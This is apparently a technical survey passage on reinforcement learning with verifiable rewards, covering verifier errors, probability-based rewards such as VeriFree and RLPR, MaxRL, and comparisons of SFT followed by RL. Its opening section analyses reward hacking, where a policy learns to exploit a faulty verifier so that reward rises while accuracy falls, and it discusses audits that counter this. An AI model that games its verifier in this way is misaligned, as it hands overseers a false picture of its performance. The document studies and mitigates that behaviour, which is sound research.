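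*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone can't show whether a model is exploiting its verifier. The proof assumes a verifier that accepts every right response and some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of responses the verifier accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the model's accuracy is $p(1-q)$. RL raises $p$ regardless of how $q$ changes. If $p$ rises from 50 to 60 percent while $q$ rises from 30 to 50 percent, the reward goes up but accuracy falls from 35 to 30 percent.

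Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model's parameters connect right responses ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected responses ($N$). Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the three groups. With very small training steps, $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour right responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so errors that are already common tend to spread. In a simulation that started with $q$ at 10 percent, accuracy improved along with the reward. When $q$ started at 30 percent, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the start.

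The proof about the training record compares a case where everything the verifier accepts is right with one where some of it is wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so the responses and gradients are also the same, and no monitor that uses only these three can tell the cases apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of right responses. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that nothing else is known about which responses are right. In practice, anyone who reads an empty response can see that it is wrong, but reading it adds information that the verifier didn't supply.

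Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit. Their method uses audits to find a parameter change that makes the audited errors less likely, then removes any part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate. To a first approximation, any drop in accepted errors then comes with an equal rise in correct responses.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B with a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the correct two digits. After GRPO without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the responses to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when they audited every accepted response, and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter. This is an easy case for audits because the prompt invited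 one particular error, which even a small sample would often catch, and because the audits were always correct.

The same audits could be used more simply, by withholding the reward from every error they catch. If a random quarter of accepted responses were audited, an exploit would be rewarded only 75 percent of the time. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, training no longer fully collapsed when "python" was rewarded 80 percent of the time, and at 50 percent almost no harm remained. Random spot checks might therefore prevent much of the damage without a special correction, provided that the model can learn to give right answers more often than the exploit is rewarded.

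## Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A rule-based verifier fails on answers that its programmer didn't foresee, and a policy can learn to fool a judge. Several teams have therefore trained reasoning models without either. The policy writes its reasoning, the training program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to that answer after the reasoning. With short answers, this works about as well as RL with a judge. With long ones, such as proofs, the model learns almost nothing from the plain probability, and rewarding the log probability instead turns RL into supervised finetuning.

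### From exact match to probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive their method, VeriFree, from the ordinary RL objective. They split a response into the reasoning $z$ and the final answer $y$, and assume that only one string, the reference answer $y^*$, is correct. If the policy samples both parts and earns 1 for an exact match, its expected reward on question $x$ is

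$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

Only one term of the sum is nonzero, so the expected match reward equals the expected value of $q(z) = \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$, the probability of the reference answer. The model can compute $q(z)$ in a single pass over the reference answer, without generating an answer of its own.

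Using $q(z)$ as the reward also removes the randomness of sampling the answer. Suppose that in the biscuit problem a quarter of the chains of thought multiply the fractions, after which the policy writes 1/2 with a probability of 0.9. After the other chains it writes 1/2 with a probability of 0.02. Both rewards average 0.24, but the match reward has a variance of 0.182 and $q$ has a variance of 0.145. Zhou and colleagues prove that using $q$ can't increase the variance of the gradient estimate either. The reduction is modest in this example because the reasoning nearly determines the answer. It would be larger if the answer were still uncertain after the reasoning.

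The reward now depends on the model's parameters, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[q(z)]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,q(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;+\;q(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\big]$$

The first part is the policy gradient for the reasoning, with $q(z)$ as the reward. The second part is the SFT gradient for the reference answer, weighted by $q(z)$. In practice, Zhou and colleagues subtract the average reward of the question's other rollouts from $q(z)$ in the first part and leave $q(z)$ unchanged in the second.

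The second weight makes training on the answer depend on the reasoning. The model learns to write 1/2 after a chain that multiplies the fractions, but if the chain divides them and gets 9/8, $q$ is close to zero and training barely pushes the model to write 1/2. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, give the SFT part full weight after every chain. Zhou and colleagues object that these methods train the model to write a reference answer of 6 apples even after reasoning that concludes there are 7.

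VeriFree removes errors in comparing the model's answer with the reference answer, but not errors in the answer key. If the key wrongly listed 9/8, VeriFree would still reward the reasoning chains that divide.

### VeriFree and a trained judge

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with general-verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge that Math-Verify's testers also used. The table shows accuracy on two broad multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and the harder SuperGPQA.

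| Model | Test | Before RL | Judge | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did as well as the judge or slightly better, and the 8B model learned in fewer steps with it. A model's own probabilities can therefore replace a trained judge without lowering scores on these tests. The small differences don't show that probability is the better reward, because the judge's reward also included penalties for a bad format and for answers whose length differed from the reference, and either penalty could have helped or hurt.

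Splicing in the reference answer can cause the tokenizer to merge the last character before the answer with the answer's first character. The model would then train on a token sequence it would never have generated. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the reasoning one character before the end of the tag that introduces the answer. Cutting at the end of the tag made training unstable.

### RLPR and the mean token probability

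The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can ruin the reward. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, reward the mean instead:

$$r(z)=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t}\pi_\theta\big(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t}\big)$$

They compare two sequences of token probabilities, (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The product of the second is five times that of the first, but their means are 0.54 and 0.55. An unexpected synonym in the reference answer therefore lowers the mean much less than the product. However, the mean is not the probability of any event, so training on it no longer maximises the chance of an exact match. The mean can also be high after bad reasoning, since the later words of an answer are often easy to predict from the earlier ones.

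To correct for such easy words, Yu and colleagues subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and set negative results to zero. Under GRPO, subtracting the same number from every rollout for a question does not change the advantages, so only the cut-off can matter, by giving the same zero reward to all reasoning that lowers the reference answer's score. Yu and colleagues also filter out questions whose rollouts all get similar rewards. Without the subtraction and cut-off, the score on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems, fell from 55.4 to 52.7, and without the filter it fell to 52.5.

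They trained on 77,000 questions, none of them from mathematics. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, three of which are mathematical.

| Model | Before RL | Rule-based verifier | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

For Qwen, a model trained with general-verifier averaged 52.0 and VeriFree averaged 49.4. Yu and colleagues reproduced VeriFree themselves, because its developers had released results only for Qwen3, and found it sensitive to the prompt. In a test with a 3B model, one choice of prompt lowered VeriFree's score by 8 points but hardly affected RLPR's.

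Answer length probably explains much of the difference between the two methods. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the product in their setup, which has no limit on answer length, the score on TheoremQA fell to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4. VeriFree, which limits answers to six tokens, reached 47.6.

Yu and colleagues also tested how well each reward separates right responses from wrong ones. People labelled eight responses to each of 100 questions, half general and half mathematical. Separation was measured by AUC, the chance that a right response gets a higher reward than a wrong response to the same question, with ties counting half. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, AUC equals $(1+J)/2$, where J is Youden's J. On general questions, the rule-based verifier had an AUC of 0.61 (a J of 0.22) and general-verifier had 0.69 (0.38). On mathematics, they had 0.95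 and 0.92. The mean token probability had a higher AUC than general-verifier on both kinds of question, even when a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters computed it. Such a small model can do this because the reasoning usually states its conclusion already, so the model only has to recognise whether the reference answer fits.

### Answers with several valid wordings

VeriFree's derivation assumes that only one string is correct, but the answer to the biscuit problem could be written as "1/2", "0.5" or "half a cup". If the reference answer is "1/2", the reward leaves out the probability of the other forms, just as a string-matching program would reject them. A policy that is certain of the amount may write "1/2" with a probability of 0.5 and "0.5" with a probability of 0.45, and it then receives a reward of only 0.5. This does little harm if every correct chain of thought loses the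 same share of its reward, because the ranking of the chains doesn't change. But when the share differs, a sound chain that works in decimals gets a lower reward than an equally sound one that works in fractions.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters in mathematics by training Qwen3-1.7B on the MATH training set with and without equivalent forms of the reference answers, which they collected using a stronger model. The extra forms helped only slightly. But mathematical answers have few common variants, and the SFT part of the gradient trains the model to prefer the reference form.

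Free-text answers have far more variants. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 reword the reference answers and tracked the probabilities that models gave to the rewordings during training. Models trained with RLPR gave them lower probabilities than models trained with DARL did. DARL adds a small bonus to RLPR's reward when the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference answer. The bonus is based on the assumption that such an answer is probably a valid alternative, which the method does not check.

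On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.5 with DARL and 37.0 with RLPR. Most of that gap seems to come from something other than DARL's bonus. On the English version of a logic benchmark, DARL scored 42.4 without the bonus and 43.9 with it, while RLPR scored 31.9. On WritingBench, where valid answers vary most, the whole gain of 3.4 points came from the bonus.

### Success probability and its logarithm

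VeriFree and ordinary RL both maximise the probability of success, whereas supervised finetuning maximises the logarithm of a probability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what this difference means when a verifier supplies the reward. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a question. RL follows $\nabla p$, and likelihood training follows

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

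Likelihood training therefore multiplies each question's gradient by $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy solves the question. A question that the policy solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100 and one that it solves 50% of the time gets a weight of 2, whereas ordinary RL gives both a weight of 1.

The logarithm can also be expanded in terms of failure. Since $\log p=-\sum_{k\ge1}(1-p)^k/k$, and $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail,

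$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. Likelihood training also rewards the model for solving a question once in many attempts.

A training run can't estimate infinitely many terms, but the method in the paper, MaxRL, estimates the first $N$ from $N$ rollouts. If $K$ of them are right, it averages $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over those $K$, where the plain policy gradient would divide the same sum by $N$. If none are right, it makes no update. The proof is short. At least one rollout is right with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and the average over right rollouts then has an expected value of $\nabla\log p$. The expected update is therefore

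$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\,\nabla\log p=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Here, using more rollouts brings the objective closer to the likelihood, in addition to the usual effect of reducing noise in the estimate. The table compares the weights each method gives to questions of different difficulty.

| Success rate | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 rollouts | Likelihood |
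|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO already gives extra weight to hard questions, but it gives just as much to very easy ones. MaxRL subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and then divides by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the biscuit problem, where two of the eight rollouts are right, MaxRL gives the right rollouts an advantage of +3 and the wrong ones −1.

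### MaxRL in practice

The MaxRL researchers first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could train on the exact likelihood for comparison. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched likelihood training. The plain policy gradient made hardly any progress, because the untrained classifier was almost never right.

Next they trained a tiny model to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than RLOO (a form of ordinary RL) with 128, and with 16 rollouts it also beat GRPO with 128. In a third experiment, they trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for 50 epochs. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 epochs and then lost much of their pass@k. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them around epoch 30.

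The largest test used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B base models, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 rollouts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. At large $k$, it also beat the base model in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs, whereas GRPO often did worse than the base model. The MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same pass@k. Needing fewer samples is useful only when there is a way to identify the correct one, such as a proof checker.

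These experiments used reliable rewards, and MaxRL may be more fragile than GRPO when the verifier is faulty. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier accepts one, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 and MaxRL gives it +7. When half the group earns a reward, both methods give each rewarded rollout +1, so MaxRL doesn't just multiply GRPO's advantages by a constant.

Full likelihood weighting may not be best even with perfect rewards. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies the weights $p^{-\gamma}$, which give ordinary RL at $\gamma=0$ and likelihood training at $\gamma=1$. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on groups with only one or two successes, where the gradient estimate is noisiest. Zheng shows theoretically that a value below 1 can therefore improve the model more per update, depending on the test metric and on how readily the model improves on hard questions.

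### Does RL make new problems solvable?

MaxRL's gains at large $k$ are relevant to a dispute about whether RLVR extends what a model can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions and found that the trained ones led at pass@1 but fell behind once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. The paper concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and adds no new ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objected that pass@k counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. When a judge model also had to approve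 the reasoning, the RL-trained model led at every $k$ up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025, though there was little or no difference on MATH-500, AMC and Minerva. Luck can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues had read the base model's reasoning on the hardest questions it solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 in GSM8K and 5 of 6 in AIME 2024. A later experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems and found that ordinary RLVR made some solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but made a larger number unsolvable. When the model was updated only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The loss at large $k$ therefore seems to come mostly from continued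 training on problems that the model can already solve.

### Log-probability as the reward

MaxRL takes the logarithm of the success rate over all chains of thought. A simpler method rewards each chain with the logarithm of its own $q(z)$. If one chain gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.0001, the logarithm of the average is −0.8, while the average of the logarithms is −4.7. The log-probability reward heavily penalises every chain that makes the reference answer very unlikely, whereas MaxRL's objective can remain high if some chains succeed.

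In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on the same data. They trained instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and DeepScaleR, with 32 rollouts per question. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the model always picks its most likely token (greedy) and when it samples.

| Model and data | Match, greedy | Probability, greedy | Log-probability, greedy | Match, sampled | Probability, sampled | Log-probability, sampled |
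|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 25.8 |

With greedy answers, the three rewards perform nearly equally well, apart from a small lead for the probability-based ones with Llama on DeepScaleR. With sampled answers, log-probability does much worse, because the logarithm rewards a model for spreading its probability over several answers. Suppose that after a certain kind of reasoning the right answer is 1/2 in 70 percent of cases and 9/8 in the rest. The average probability reward is highest if the model always writes 1/2, while the average log-probability reward is highest if it writes 1/2 with probability 0.7 and 9/8 with probability 0.3. A model trained to do the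 latter is right 70 percent of the time with greedy answers but only 58 percent of the time with sampled ones.

The same hedging also leads the model to give the reference answers a much higher probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measure this with perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per token. For Llama on MATH, perplexity was 13.9 with the match reward, 7.1 with probability and 2.2 with log-probability. A typical reference token thus had a probability of about 0.07 with the match reward and 0.45 with log-probability. The difference is important for someone who wants to know how sure the model is, though it matters little if they only want one right answer.

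Kwiatkowski and colleagues also ran SFT on the reference answers alone, without reasoning, and Llama's score on MATH fell from 17.1 to 14.4 percent. This shows that the reasoning was essential, but not that RL beats SFT in general, because the SFT demonstrations didn't include any reasoning.

### Reasoning that shrinks on long proofs

A proof has no short final answer to check, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues treated the whole proof as the reference answer. They trained on about 50,000 proofs, with four rollouts per proof, and measured the average log-probability per token of unseen reference proofs.

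| Training | Llama, log-probability | Llama, reasoning tokens | Qwen, log-probability | Qwen, reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2871 | 474 | −1.1838 | 226 |
| Probability reward | −1.2859 | 470 | −1.1862 | 225 |
| Mean token probability | −1.1157 | 9 | −1.0217 | 10 |
| Log-probability reward | −1.1124 | 9 | −1.0174 | 5 |
| SFT without reasoning | −1.1127 | 5 | −1.0172 | 5 |

The models learned almost nothing when the reward was the plain probability of the reference answer. At a log-probability of −1.29 per token, a 300-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-168}$, and VeriFree multiplies both parts of its gradient by that number, which makes the gradient nearly zero. Using the logarithm as the reward avoids this problem because the same probability becomes a reward of ordinary size, −386.

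But the log-probability reward also made the reasoning disappear. The few remaining tokens were mostly formatting, and the result was within 0.0003 of SFT's. The same pattern appeared with long answers to everyday instructions. On MATH and DeepScaleR, the reasoning became shorter at first but then recovered.

The gradient shows why the results coincide. For one question, a log-probability reward gives

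$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\log q(z)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

where $b$ is the average reward of the question's other rollouts. Once every chain of thought has shrunk to the same few tokens, every rollout earns the same reward. The first part is then zero, and what is left is exactly the SFT gradient for the reference answer. RL on reference answers therefore becomes SFT when differences in the reasoning stop affecting the reward and the answer part keeps its full weight. With short mathematical answers the first condition fails, because good reasoning makes the right answer far more likely.

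Putting full weight on the answer also makes a wrong reference answer affect training more. If the answer to the biscuit problem were wrongly stored as 21, it would have no effect under GRPO and almost none under VeriFree, but a log-probability reward would train the model to write 21 after any reasoning, as SFT would.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues can only partly explain why the reasoning shrinks. Before training, shorter chains of thought tended to have a higher log-probability for the reference answer, so RL favoured them from the start. Penalties for short reasoning or for moving away from the original model kept the chains long but made the results worse. The researchers also taught the model, before starting RL, to write proofs after its usual reasoning. The chains then kept their length, but the final result only matched SFT.

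They suggest that a model may do enough hidden computation while writing a long answer to make separate reasoning unnecessary. The choice of measure may also contribute, because a theorem can have many valid proofs, and reasoning that leads to a different one lowers the probability of the stored text. Log-probability measures how well the model predicts that text, so we can't tell from these results which model writes more correct proofs.

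Longer training may also change the outcome. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that JEPO's developers beat SFT on long answers using about ten times as much training, larger batches and a lower learning rate. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' shorter run, Llama trained with JEPO kept 34 tokens of reasoning and reached −1.1104, only marginally better than SFT.

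## Adding reinforcement learning to supervised finetuning on the same problems

On long proofs, RL with a log-probability reward did no better than SFT. With short answers and a verifier, RL can still improve a model that has already learned from good worked solutions. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and then ran RL on the same problems. The model averaged 52.2 on six mathematics benchmarks after SFT and 57.0 after RL. They also found that software bugs had lowered the SFT scores in several earlier papers, which made competing methods look better than they were. In other experiments, RL added between almost nothing and 10 points, but few researchers compared it with more SFT using the same compute.

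### One set of problems for both stages

The problems come from NuminaMath, and each has a reference answer and a solution by DeepSeek-R1. The dataset's creators removed solutions that were longer than 8,192 tokens or that Math-Verify marked wrong, so the reference answers are used both to filter the demonstrations for SFT and to compute the reward for RL.

SFT made three passes through the data. RL then ran for 500 GRPO steps without a KL penalty, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The order is the same as in ReFT, but the teacher is a strong reasoning model instead of GPT-3.5, which wrote short solutions for ReFT. Limozin and colleagues ran both stages three times with different random seeds.

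### Two bugs that weakened SFT

A batch of long solutions doesn't fit into a GPU's memory at once, so training software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and then updates the model. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can save more memory by moving the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, to the computer's main memory. A September 2024 change to the library introduced a bug in this mode, so that only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimizer. If the software split a batch into eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the solutions had no effect on the update.

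The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed. Suppose micro-batch $b$ contains $n_b$ solution tokens with a total loss of $S_b$, and there are $B$ micro-batches. The correct loss per token and the one that OpenRLHF computed are

$$L_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\sum_b S_b}{\sum_b n_b},\qquad L_{\text{bug}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_b\frac{S_b}{n_b}$$

The two are equal only when all micro-batches are the same length. If one has 1,000 tokens and another 9,000, the faulty formula gives each token in the shorter one nine times as much weight.

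Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and compared the results with those from verl, a framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

| Software used for SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

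The optimizer bug alone lowered scores by about 5 points, more than RL later added in mathematics. The averaging bug lowered scores by less than 1 point, which is within the variation between runs, but fixing it also made the training loss steadier. A model that had gone through the faulty SFT still scored lower after RL.

Poor training settings can lower an SFT baseline's score as much as the bugs do. SRFT, one of the competing methods, was compared with an SFT baseline trained with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size that Limozin and colleagues used. When Limozin and colleagues ran SFT with that baseline's settings, the model scored 48.3 instead of 53.8. The better baseline cut SRFT's lead over SFT on these benchmarks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

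### What RL added after corrected SFT

The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores after SFT, after a short RL run and after the full one.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, then 50 RL steps | SFT, then 500 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.6 | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.2 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
| AMC | 65.4 | 70.3 | 73.2 |
| MATH-500 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| Minerva | 40.6 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.7 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
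| **Mathematics average** | 52.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.6 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.2 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| **Average of these three** | 52.4 | 59.2 | 59.9 |

The averages after SFT and after 500 RL steps varied by only 0.2 to 1.1 points between runs, so the gains aren't due to chance. But RL added just 1.6 points on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, compared with 6.8 on AIME 2024, which Qwen had partly memorised. Memorisation is less likely to explain the gains for Llama-3.1-8B, which had shown little sign of it. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.9 after SFT to 43.7 after RL, and its score on AIME 2024 from 7.0 to 16.5.

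The 7.5-point gain outside mathematics comes mostly from GPQA-Diamond, where 50 steps of RL on mathematics problems raised the score from 24.6 after SFT to 39.6. The average gain on the other two benchmarks was 3.2 points. The GPQA-Diamond score after SFT was about what random guessing among four options would give. RL probably repaired damage that SFT had done to the way the model answered such questions, since 50 steps on mathematics problems could hardly have taught it that much science.

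Shorter responses may explain part of the gain in mathematics too. The test cut off responses at 8,192 tokens. During RL, the average length on the training problems fell from about 5,000 to 3,700 tokens, so the trained model probably reached the limit less often. Limozin and colleagues didn't run comparisons with a format reward or a random reward, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on the reference answers.

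### Methods that mix demonstrations into RL

If all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal from it, but a demonstration still contains a correct solution. Several teams have therefore combined RL and SFT in a single stage, known as mixed-policy training. LUFFY adds one DeepSeek-R1 solution to each group of seven rollouts. ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on problems that the policy fails. Prefix-RFT gives the policy the beginning of a demonstration and has it generate the rest. HPT uses SFT when every rollout for a problem fails and GRPO otherwise, while SRFT adds the SFT and RL losses in every batch.

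All five methods used the same 46,000 problems, and their developers reported better results than SFT followed by RL. But the SFT in those comparisons was weak, because of the bugs or, for SRFT, because of its settings. The methods ran in verl, so the optimizer bug lowered only the scores they were compared with. For ReLIFT and HPT, the explanation for the weak SFT is partly an inference, because their developers didn't publish the full SFT settings.

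| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 59.5 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |

The developers of the mixed methods reported the Qwen scores used here, except ReLIFT's mathematics average, which comes from a rerun by Limozin and colleagues. Their rerun of LUFFY scored 46.3, so using the published figures doesn't put the mixed methods at a disadvantage. SFT followed by RL beats all five mixed methods in mathematics, but SRFT is ahead in other subjects.

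The gap is much larger for Llama, which solves few of these problems before training. LUFFY and ReLIFT started with almost no reward and never reached 30 percent in 500 steps, while RL after SFT started at about 60 percent. The mixed methods also had less chance to learn from the demonstrations. LUFFY uses 64,000 demonstrations in 500 steps, counting repeats, while three passes of SFT use 138,000. Limozin and colleagues accept that the mixed methods might catch up with longer training, and nobody had tested whether they help a model that has already had proper SFT.

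### Fifty steps of RL or more SFT

The full pipeline's lead over the mixed methods might be due to more training. To test this, Limozin and colleagues cut RL to 50 steps and raised its learning rate fivefold. The model still averaged 55.6 in mathematics, and they estimate that training took $3.63\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.65\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. By the same formula, the 500-step version takes about $14.5\times10^{19}$, so only the short version uses less compute than these mixed methods.

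These estimates also show how much SFT the compute for RL would have allowed. For a model with $N$ parameters, SFT takes about $6N$ operations per token of a demonstration. RL takes about $8N$ per token of a rollout, because the model generates the text as well as training on it. Fifty RL steps therefore use as much compute as one and a half more passes of SFT, and 500 steps use as much as 15 more.

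Limozin and colleagues' experiment shows what RL added to three passes of SFT, but they didn't run SFT for longer, so we can't tell whether RL was the best use of the extra compute. They also didn't try SFT on the model's own correct rollouts, which would have used the answer key without RL.

Other studies suggest that three passes may be too few. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of updates, many passes through a small set of long solutions work much better than fewer passes through a larger set. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites further evidence that SFT on its own needs several passes, but adds that an early checkpoint can be a better starting point for RL. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), however,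 reports that switching to RL early produced large gains during RL but lower final scores than switching after SFT had stopped improving. A large gain from RL may therefore mean only that SFT stopped too soon.

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) compares different ways of splitting eight passes through the data between SFT and RL. A little SFT followed by more RL gave the best balance of performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems. But a pass of RL takes much more compute than a pass of SFT, and the paper notes that its comparison doesn't equalise compute.

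### More SFT or RL from the same checkpoint

One experiment, on a video model, did compare RL with continued SFT. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model to solve visual puzzles, such as mazes, by generating a video of the solution. It is not a language model and writes no chain of thought, but the training question is the same. After SFT on 1.25 million examples, they trained one copy with SFT on 50,000 further examples and other copies with RL on the same 50,000. A program computed the reward, a score from 0 to 1, by locating the objects in each video and comparing them with the known solution. In another RL run, a vision-language model judged the videos instead.

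The table shows the average benchmark score on 50 kinds of puzzle from the training set and 50 new kinds.

| Further training | Sampler in the test | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | UniPC | 0.641 | 0.300 | 0.470 |
| More SFT | UniPC | 0.679 | 0.328 | 0.503 |
| RL with the program | CPS | 0.719 | 0.377 | 0.548 |
| RL with the program | UniPC | 0.696 | 0.347 | 0.522 |
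| RL with the judge | CPS | 0.671 | 0.345 | 0.508 |
| RL with the judge | UniPC | 0.653 | 0.342 | 0.497 |

In Xu and colleagues' main comparison, RL with the program scored 0.548 and more SFT scored 0.503. More than half of RL's 0.045 lead comes from the sampler. They tested the RL model with CPS, which it had used during training, and the SFT model with UniPC. When both used UniPC, the lead shrank to 0.019, although other sampling settings still differed.

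The benchmark also scores videos with the same kind of program that supplied the reward, so RL may have taught the model to pass that program's particular checks. The new puzzles are a better test because their scoring programs were not used in training. With UniPC, RL led on these puzzles too, by 0.019.

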